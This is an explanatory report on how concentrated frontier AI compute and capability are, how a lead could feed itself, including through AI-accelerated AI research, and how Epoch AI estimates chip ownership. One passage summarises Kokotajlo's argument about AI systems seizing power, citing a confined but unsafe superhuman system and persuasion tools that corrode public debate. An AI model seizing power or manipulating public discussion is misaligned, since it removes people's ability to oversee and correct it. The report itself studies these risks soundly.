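# Measuring the concentration of frontier AI capability and detecting points of no return

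## What is measured, and what a point of no return would be

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and to the companies that build them. Few companies build these models because they require a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models, and a handful of companies own most of the world's supply. Economists use the term "concentration" for the degree to which a few holders have most of something, whether compute, customers or capability. Researchers can estimate how concentrated the industry is now, with wide margins of error. Some also worry that a leader in AI could begin to use its lead to gain a larger one, and that by the time this became obvious, no one would be willing to do what was needed to reverse it.

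### The layers of the industry

AI products depend on a chain of suppliers that the industry calls the stack, with chips at the bottom. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in November 2026. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of that to hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. Several hyperscalers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's, including Google, whose chip is the TPU. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Analysts use this unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up different kinds of chips.

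Most of these designers do not make their own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced wafers for the leading AI chips and also does the packaging that joins processor to memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia and Google compete as designers, but both rely on TSMC for manufacturing. Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that TSMC earned three quarters of the revenue of all foundries that make only other companies' designs.

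Data centres, and the cloud companies that rent out their computing power, are the next layer above chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The whole cloud market, which includes much besides AI, came to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mark Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered the top ten for the first time.

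Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest developers that train the models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while the labs inside Google and Meta mostly use their parent companies' chips. The developer with the highest-scoring model changes over time. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on an index that combines many tests into one scale, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, four months behind the leading models.

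Applications, the top layer, include chatbots, coding assistants, office software, and the many products that other companies build on a rented model. One company can own parts of several layers. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, trains models and puts them into its search engine and office suite. OpenAI owns few chips but serves around a billion users directly.

Nobody knows yet which layer of the AI industry will end up with the power. In *Who Wins AI?*, Maximilian Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, the value goes to applications. If they are interchangeable but expensive, it goes to infrastructure. If they are expensive and hard for customers to swap, a few large companies earn oligopoly profits. If they are cheap but differ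 by field, there are many small frontiers, each dependent on somebody's proprietary data. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios. If Gahntz is right, regulators who monitor only model developers could see healthy competition for years while control of chips and compute became concentrated.

### Counting by company, by group and by country

The choice of holder matters as much as the choice of layer. An analyst can attribute chips to the developer that uses them, the corporate group that owns them, or the country where they are located.

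The standard summary of such a count is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. It ranges from near 0, when there are many tiny holders, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives big holders more weight. One company with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10% each together add 400.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a reference figure of about 16 million H100-equivalents for the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers together used about 38% of that. According to the same newsletter, Google owned around a quarter of all compute and Meta roughly a tenth. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The points in the last column below are calculated from these shares.

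| Holder | What the estimate covers | Combined share | Points they add to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Compute that five developers used, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 38% | about 325 |
| Corporate group | Compute that five hyperscalers owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% | at least 1,150 |
| Country | Compute in the United States and China, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 82% | about 5,300 |

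The rows describe largely the same chips. The industry looks fairly open when measured by developer, although the other 62% of users could add a few hundred points if some of them are large, and it is close to a monopoly when measured by country. People who disagree about whether AI is "concentrated" are often reading different rows. Each row suits a different concern: who could train the next model, who could refuse to rent out the machines, and whose government could give orders to both.

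### A high level, a rising level, a self-feeding lead and an irreversible one

Writers on AI often conflate four conditions: concentration is high, concentration is rising, a lead reinforces itself by yielding money, data or tools that the leader uses to extend it, and a lead can no longer be reversed. Each of the first three can hold without the next.

The cloud market is highly concentrated, but its concentration is not rising. According to Haranas's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 62% of the market in the third quarter of 2025 and 61% a year later. Their combined contribution to the HHI fell from 1,410 to about 1,290 because Amazon lost three points and Google gained three.

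The share of AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This does not establish that having more compute helped them acquire still more. A company can buy chips with profits from advertising or retail, and the chips need not strengthen its position in AI. SpaceX, for example, expanded its data centres quickly and then rented part of them to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own.

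OpenAI's early lead probably reinforced itself. ChatGPT brought in users and investors, and their money paid for more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Anthropic still overtook it on capability. Anthropic had a similar loop that ran faster, and its spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

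A lead can also become very hard to reverse without a feedback loop. If competitors would need a decade and several governments' money to match TSMC, then its position is out of their reach for most practical purposes, even in a year when its market share stays flat.

Tipping is the process by which one supplier pulls away from its rivals because its lead helps it extend that lead. A market tips when the leader's feedback loop moves it forward faster than its rivals can advance through their own loops and by copying, hiring and buying, so a feedback loop alone is not enough. Competition authorities and courts use their own wording, which varies by jurisdiction.

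### Dating a point of no return

A point of no return is the date after which no available response would reverse the concentration without unacceptable losses. To estimate that date, an analyst must first specify who could act, what they could do, and what losses they would accept.

Take an actor *a*, such as a competition authority, a cloud company or a national government. Let *R* be the set of responses open to it, *C(r, t)* the cost of reversing the concentration by response *r* if the actor begins at time *t*, and *B* the most it would accept. Cost here includes disruption and political damage as well as money. The actor's own point of no return is then

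*T(a)* = the last date *t* at which the cheapest *r* in *R* has *C(r, t)* ≤ *B*.

The point of no return for all actors together is the latest of their individual dates. A coalition also counts as an actor, and it may be able to respond in ways that none of its members can alone.

These dates can be years apart. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their joint share grows by a third each year, passes one half after about 3.2 years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Suppose that reversal is practical only while the share is below half. An authority that needs three years to open a case and enforce a remedy would then have to start within about two months. On the same trajectory, a cloud company that could withhold capacity from the pair at six months' notice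 would have more than two and a half years before it had to give notice.

A new statute or a faster court procedure also moves the date later. The date moves earlier when customers rebuild their business around one supplier. A merger also moves it earlier, because a later order to undo the merger cannot take back knowledge the companies have already shared. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives this as a reason remedies after the fact often come too late in digital markets.

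Three older ideas resemble a point of no return but are narrower. The first is antitrust's entrenched monopoly, a dominant position in a defined market that neither new entrants nor growing rivals are eroding. Such a monopoly has passed the point of no return for its competitors, but a legislature may still have a remedy. Vipra and Korinek, for example, keep a break-up like AT&T's as the last resort for AI companies.

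*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets a far higher bar: a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A company could become impossible to dislodge from its market without coming close to that. A developer could also conceivably gain such an advantage from a system it had never sold, and counting customers would not detect this.

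*The date of AI Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, is about AI systems seizing power, but the structure of its argument also applies to companies. Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the day people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so, which may come years before any visible takeover. He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other groups are about to release their own. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that people don't listen to warnings. The third is the closest to the economics of concentration, because the profits from the lead make it harder to reverse. In this example, modest AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.

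Kokotajlo concedes that influence might drain away over several years and might already be doing so. In that case no single day is special, and a critic could fairly object that the word "point" misdescribes a gradual decline. The definition by cost still works, because a slowly rising cost crosses any given limit on some date. But that date depends on the choice of limit as much as on what happens in the world, so anyone who announces a date should also state the limit.

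### Why the acceptable cost is in dispute

How much to sacrifice to reverse the concentration of AI capability depends on how bad that concentration is, and people who study AI disagree about this more than one would expect from the antitrust tradition.

The case against concentration starts with the usual harms of monopoly. Vipra and Korinek expect a dominant developer to charge more, supply less and have less reason to improve quality. They add harms that arise because the technology has so many uses. A developer can cut off a customer that competes with it, and a business that depends on one model may not survive losing access. A flaw in a widely used model affects every industry that uses it. Rich incumbents can also lobby for rules that favor them. Gahntz makes a broader political objection, that a few companies should not hold power over the technology and that democratic government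 should come first.

Vipra and Korinek also give a safety argument for concentration. Developers in close competition may skimp on safety research and release dangerous capabilities early to avoid falling behind. A responsible developer with no close rival could delay release, which would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. A small number of developers is also easier to monitor. Finally, a monopolist tends to sell less than competing firms would, which could help if each sale does some harm to third parties.

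Vipra and Korinek then argue that the same market power could instead reduce safety. Monopoly profits give a leader more to spend on more powerful models, and market power lets it demand better terms from suppliers of chips and talent, so concentration could speed up dangerous development. Such a company may also weaken its regulator. They do not settle which effect is larger, and they argue from incentives, without data on how safety spending changes as rivals drop out. They recommend keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

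The safety argument for concentration requires a leader comfortable enough with its lead to slow down, and the number of developers is a poor guide to whether a leader would do so. A field of two or three developers who trade first place every few months is highly concentrated, but they have strong reasons to race. That describes late 2026 fairly well. An HHI cannot distinguish a secure leader from one with a rival a few weeks behind, so anyone making the safety argument also needs to know the size of the lead.

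## How a lead could come to feed itself

The company with the best AI model can extend its lead by spending its extra revenue on compute, spreading its fixed costs over more customers, learning from more users, and using its own models for AI research. But rivals also learn from whatever the leader publishes or sells.

### Revenue, compute and the cost of being small

The most familiar feedback loop is financial. A developer with the best model attracts customers, spends their payments on compute, uses the compute to train a better model, and attracts more customers. Any of these steps can fail. A rival with less revenue may still have more compute, because it can fund its purchases from other businesses or investors. A training run can go wrong, or a rival can find a more efficient method. Customers also have to notice that a model is better and switch to it.

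Easy switching speeds up this loop but also makes it easier to reverse. If customers move to the best model within weeks, a new leader earns more almost immediately, but loses that income just as fast when another company overtakes it. Multi-homing (using several competing suppliers at once) has much the same effect. A leader whose customers are locked in gains revenue more slowly but keeps it after its model has fallen behind, which gives it time to recover.

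Vipra and Korinek also argue that a developer's average cost falls as it sells more. It must pay for compute, data and staff to train a model, however few customers it gets. Adapting the model to a special purpose costs much less, and each answer costs very little. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost over $100 million, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a conversation with ChatGPT probably cost "single-digit cents". On efficiency alone, a single producer would be best, because rivals who train similar models pay for the same work twice.

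If *F* is the fixed cost, *v* the cost of serving one unit and *q* the number of units sold, the average cost is *F/q + v*. With a fixed cost of $1 billion and a serving cost of $1 per unit, a company that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2, and a rival that sells a quarter as many has an average cost of $5. The larger company can charge $3 and make a profit, while a rival that matches that price loses money.

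That advantage weakens as serving costs rise. With a serving cost of $10, the averages are $11 and $14, so the larger company is only about 20% cheaper instead of 60%. Vipra and Korinek wrote when most people used these models for short chats. Agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, use far more computation. In August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). List prices overstate OpenAI's own costs, but the figure is still far higher than a few cents per conversation.

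The cost argument also depends on both companies paying the same fixed cost. A follower that only tries to match last year's best model pays much less, since it needs less compute and can hire from a larger pool of engineers. For this reason, Vipra and Korinek expect a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

They were more cautious about how long a first mover would stay ahead. In 2023 they thought much of the apparent progress might come from turning existing technology into products, in which case an early leader would keep its position only by spending heavily on marketing and distribution. But they added that if models could improve themselves even a little, progress would be fast and sustained, and only companies that invested even more up front would keep a lasting advantage.

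### What user data adds

Each time someone uses a search engine or an online map, the supplier learns something about what people want. In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) build a mathematical model of markets in which this information makes it cheaper to improve quality. Their main example is web search.

Two firms compete over many periods for a fixed population of users, each of whom picks one service per period. Prices play no part, and each firm's revenue is proportional to its share of users, as it might be with advertising. Let Δ be firm 1's quality minus firm 2's. Firm 1's share of users is then

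*D₁* = (1 + Δ)/2, for Δ between −1 and 1.

Equal quality splits the market in half, and a quality gap of 1 gives the better firm all of it. The firms take turns investing. To raise its quality by *x*, firm *i* pays

*c* = γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *Dᵢ*),

where *Dᵢ* is the share it had in the previous period. The parameter γ measures how hard quality is to improve, and α measures how much user data helps. A firm that had every user escapes the second term altogether, while a firm that had none pays it in full.

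Prüfer and Schottmüller show that a duopoly of this kind almost always tips, even if neither firm does anything abusive. A small quality advantage brings more users, more users make the next improvement cheaper, and the firm with cheaper improvements makes more of them. For the market to stay shared over *T* periods, the starting value of Δ has to fall within a range narrower than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(*T*/2). With α = 0.4 and γ = 1, values from one of their examples, that range covers less than 7% of the possible starting points after 30 periods and less than half a percent after 60.

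Once one firm has the whole market, neither firm has much reason to invest. The loser knows the winner can match any improvement more cheaply. If the winner cares enough about future profits, it first pushes its rival out of the market entirely and then stops improving its product. Its data remains a threat to anyone who might try to return. A newcomer with the same kind of business would need more than half the market right after its first investment, unless its technology were much cheaper.

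This differs from the older economics of learning curves, in which a firm's unit cost falls as it makes more of a product, such as aircraft. The leader's cost falls first, but it approaches a floor, where further output saves almost nothing. As long as the follower sells something each period, its costs keep falling too, so the two eventually compete on equal terms. The market can still tip to the leader if the follower's sales fall to zero before it catches up.

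Prüfer and Schottmüller put no upper limit on quality, so the leader in their model can always make another improvement at a lower cost than its rival. They acknowledge that with a ceiling, the leader would run out of improvements and the follower would close in, as in the learning-curve result. Tipping would also stop if both firms could use everyone's data. Both would then pay γ*x*²/2, and a larger share today would no longer make later improvements cheaper. It is less clear whether society would gain, because two active firms also pay for two sets of investments. In their numerical results, society gains from sharing when user data matters a lot.

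This model may not describe frontier AI well. Vipra and Korinek considered the effects of user data real but "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale, and developers can also produce training data with their own models, so α may be small. Some uses may also have a ceiling. Once two chatbots both answer everyday questions about as well as anyone could wish, more conversations will not give either one an advantage. No such ceiling is in sight for long software projects or scientific research.

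AI products also become outdated quickly. Prüfer and Schottmüller's proof that the market tips still holds when quality decays between periods, but only if the decay is slow enough. With the values above, a product has to keep more than about 90% of its quality from one period to the next. A model that looks dated after six months might not meet that condition.

Data from one market can help a firm in another, though, and this could matter more than the data from chatbots alone. Prüfer and Schottmüller call this a domino effect and give the example of Google, which learned so much about places from search queries that it could build better maps. A company with a search engine, an office suite and a phone system can draw such data from more markets than a company that only sells a model.

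### What lets rivals catch up

Published research used to be the simplest way to catch up. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI was the first to make it a commercial success. Since then, according to Vipra and Korinek, OpenAI has withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4, and Google has begun to hold papers back until it has turned the work into products. Rivals can still learn unpublished details by hiring people who know them.

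A follower can also learn from the leader by training its own model on answers from the leader's model. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 with Alpaca, a small model trained on output from ChatGPT. Vipra and Korinek cite a later test in which such imitations did well on general requests but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals. That evidence comes from small models and is now three years old. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are four months behind is a better sign of how much followers catch up, but it combines every way of catching up and doesn't separate their contributions.

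A newcomer can skip most of the fixed cost in Vipra and Korinek's argument by starting from an open-weight model that another company built. This limits how far behind a competent rival can fall, but it does not put that rival in the lead.

Falling hardware prices make it cheaper each year to match the previous year's frontier. They help less with reaching the current one, because the leader can buy the new chips too and may have ordered them earlier.

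Diminishing returns also make it harder for a leader to extend its lead. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with compute, but each further step takes a multiple of the compute used before. Suppose every doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a test score. A developer with twice its rival's compute is then one step ahead, whether the two have 2 units and 1 or 200 and 100. It can widen the gap only by increasing that ratio. You's estimates imply that Anthropic's spending on compute grows by about a third a year relative to OpenAI's. At that pace, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to gain one extra step.

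This is less reassuring if customers care mainly about which developer is ahead. A one-step lead that brings in most of the industry's revenue can pay for a great deal of compute, even when that compute adds little capability.

### A small model of a lead

A simple equation can put the gains and the catching up together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

next quarter's lead = (1 + *r* − *d*) × this quarter's lead + chance.

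Reinvestment, *r*, is the fraction that the leader adds to its lead each quarter because it is ahead. Catch-up, *d*, is the fraction of the lead that rivals close each quarter by copying, hiring and buying. Chance covers events such as an unusually good training run. The term in brackets is the lead multiplier, the factor by which a lead grows or shrinks each quarter, apart from chance.

| Reinvestment *r* | Catch-up *d* | Multiplier | What happens to a lead |
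|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 | halves in about 4.3 quarters |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | halves in about 6.6 quarters |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.05 | doubles in about 14.2 quarters |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | doubles in about 7.3 quarters |

A lead feeds itself when the multiplier is above 1. Below 1, the leader still benefits from its lead, but rivals close the gap faster than those benefits widen it. With these numbers, greater secrecy alone, which lowers *d* from 0.25 to 0.20, makes a lead last longer but does not raise the multiplier above 1. Stronger reinvestment does, even without greater secrecy. Once the multiplier is above 1, the same change in secrecy roughly halves the time a lead takes to double.

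The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will grow or shrink. Over ten quarters, a lead of 20 points with a quarterly multiplier of 0.85 shrinks to about 4 points, while a lead of 2 points with a multiplier of 1.10 grows to more than 5. The shrinking lead is the larger of the two for most of that time, so someone who watched only the size of the gap would worry about the wrong company.

The multiplier also determines how much luck matters. At 0.85, most of the benefit of one good training run is gone after two years. At 1.10 the benefit grows, so the company that ends up dominant may just have been lucky early on. Random swings also make it hard to estimate the multiplier from a short series of measured gaps.

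Prüfer and Schottmüller's market model fits this pattern. When α = 0.4, γ = 1 and firms look only one period ahead, any departure from an even balance grows by a factor of 1.2 each time one of them invests. Decay in quality lowers that factor.

Both *r* and *d* would change over time. Diminishing returns would lower *r* as a lead grew, and *d* would fall if investors gave up on the followers. In the same industry, a small lead could therefore fade while a large one kept growing. An outside shock, or a new technology that raised *r*, could then push a market past the threshold within a few quarters. The most likely such technology is AI that does AI research.

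### How much AI speeds up AI research

A better model can help its developer write code, run experiments and find errors, and so build the next model sooner, which helps more. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement if it becomes strong enough to run with little human work. By late 2026, outsiders had evidence about it from two companies.

OpenAI's September report mostly describes activity. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. They were also writing more code and running more experiments per person. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these numbers, because the research steps that are hardest to automate will hold up the rest. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level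 planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. This time, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model for its users.

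The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed staff for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. The team measured progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

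METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its previous level. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Different ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Many of these tests have clear right answers, while much of research does not.

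METR's other work shows the gap between such tests and research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on tasks relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits OpenAI's account that agents have taken over much of the execution but few of the decisions about what is worth doing.

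Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration, because it is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of released models alone could be read as one sudden jump, with no change in the pace before or after it.

Public statements did not help much either. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public statement in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A factor of two is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that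 AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed that line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

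A faster pace does not prove that the loop will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He finds the first step much stronger than he had expected. The second is less certain, because research also needs compute for experiments. If compute were already a strict limit, extra labour would have made little difference, and METR's estimate rules that out. Compute could still become a strict limit later. He has changed his mind only a little about the third step.

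OpenAI's September report hints that compute is already scarce. On 7 August, the company put security restrictions on experiments with Astra, its strongest model. The computing time allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved other work onto the idle chips and made up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had useful experiments waiting. If this is typical, the research loop depends on the revenue loop, because a company cannot get far ahead through automated research unless it can also pay for the chips.

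The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a stronger conclusion from the same estimate of Anthropic's pace. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Davidson also expects automation sooner than he previously did, but he is less sure that progress would then continue to accelerate. Neither forecast covers the gap between companies. Research could become ten times faster at every developer without changing their order.

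### Whether the speed-up belongs to one company

Suppose that a leader and a follower each gain 10 points a year on some index, and the follower is 5 points, or six months, behind. AI then doubles the speed of research. The table shows where the two stand a year after the leader speeds up.

| Who speeds up | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present score |
|---|---|---|
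| Only the leader | 15 points | 18 months |
| The leader, then the follower six months later | 10 points | 6 months |
| Both at once | 5 points | 3 months |

In the first case, the gap keeps growing for as long as only the leader has the faster methods. The second case occurs if each company has to reach a certain level of capability before its own models become useful for research. The gap then doubles in points but stays the same in months. The third case is possible if the follower can rent the leader's models and use them as well as the leader does, and it leaves the follower fewer months behind than before.

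OpenAI and Anthropic seem most likely to fall between the second and third cases. Both had evidence of faster research within a few months of each other, and their models are of similar quality. METR's estimate is 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for models from all developers. This difference is weak evidence that a private advantage is speeding Anthropic up more than the others, because METR offers other explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

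Companies further behind are at a disadvantage, even though they can rent some of the same models. Mink argues in the newsletter The Rundown that frontier developers gain from using new models first and from having the money to use them on a large scale, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report, found that the median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only its own costs for that computation, whereas a follower that rents it pays the list price, and the margin goes to the company it is trying to catch. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public. That guess compares developers with ordinary users, so it doesn't measure the gap between one large developer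 and another.

Anthropic appears to believe that some of its advantage comes from knowledge its rivals lack. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company might give that reason, even if its rivals already knew what it had hidden. But if Anthropic is right, the secrecy keeps rivals from catching up quickly while AI makes reinvestment more productive.

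The speed-up could therefore be available only to a few leading developers. None of them would pull away from the others, and first place might keep changing hands every few months, but the group would leave the rest of the industry behind. An early sign would be open-weight models falling more than four months behind, though that figure depends on how one measures the gap.

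## Measuring who owns and who uses AI compute

No company or government publishes a register of the world's AI chips. Nvidia reports how much it earns but rarely who paid, and most developers don't disclose the size of their computing fleets. Epoch AI therefore estimates who owns the chips, and separately estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Both estimates rely on guesswork at several steps, and their margins of error are wide enough to change who ranks first.

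### From chip sales to owners

To estimate who owns AI compute, Epoch AI first works out how many AI chips each company sold, mainly from its revenue and typical prices. It converts these to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Then it divides the chips among owners. This is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which it attributes entirely to Google and Amazon through 2025. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign.

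Nvidia tells investors roughly what fraction of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google through January 2025.

Most of these estimates stop in early 2025, so Epoch AI checks them against later capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital budget going to Nvidia would have shrunk while Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. Epoch also adjusts for the discounts hyperscalers receive. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each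 dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this raises their estimated chip count by 3% to 6%.

Nvidia has changed its customer categories, so a series built from its statements can mislead. For most of 2025, it reported that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to exclude Meta, which has no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia put the share of "hyperscalers", now including Meta, at slightly over half. The combined series looks nearly flat, although the share of the biggest buyers had fallen.

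Other errors come from what the estimate leaves out. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute went to owners for whom no full breakdown exists, many of them small cloud companies. This barely affects the hyperscalers' combined share, but it means nobody can calculate a complete HHI for owners. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. And it counts chips when the maker books the sale, which may be months before they run in a data centre. Makers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 16 million in operation assumes a one-quarter delay, and its estimate falls to about 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

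Epoch AI warns that two companies' published intervals can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company owns more, because both estimates depend on how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If the figure used for Nvidia's sales is too low, both companies own more than estimated.

### A rising ownership share, and a revision

The current version of the ownership series shows the five hyperscalers' share rising from 63% to 71%. Google's quarter of the total is about 5 million H100-equivalents, and its own TPUs provide almost 4 million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

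Earlier figures were lower. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that the five owned about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), until 15 April it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so those chips were counted twice and inflated the world total by around 5%. This error seems to account for the whole difference, since dividing 71% and 63% by 1.05 gives 68% and 60%.

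The correction moved the latest figure by about four points, half of the eight-point rise in the share over nearly two years. Someone who wrote down "two-thirds" in early April and 71% in May would have recorded a sudden jump in concentration that never happened. It is safer to download the whole series again after each release and compare quarters within it.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's series still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025, and the hints about what happened next conflict. Nvidia said customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Tunguz's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue reported in November implies that hyperscalers accounted for 56%, slightly more than in January, although he may define the group differently.

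The rule that every TPU belongs to Google will also become inaccurate in 2026. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own outright, and Epoch AI expects it to receive 10% to 20% of the year's production. Keeping the rule would overstate Google's holdings, but changing it could make Google's measured share fall in a year when Google bought more chips than ever.

### From power and spending to users

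Ownership is a poor measure of how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates each developer's use separately, starting from different evidence for each. The figures below are for December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Main evidence | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
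| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | An OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | Capacity of the Colossus data centres | 615 | 551–700 |

OpenAI's disclosure is the best evidence on any developer that rents its chips, but converting gigawatts into compute requires knowing which chips use the power. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a megawatt runs about 690 H100s. It runs fewer of the newer GB200 chips, but each is much faster, so together they provide the capacity of about 1,210 H100s. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its exact mix of chips, so the estimate assumes that the capacity it added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier.

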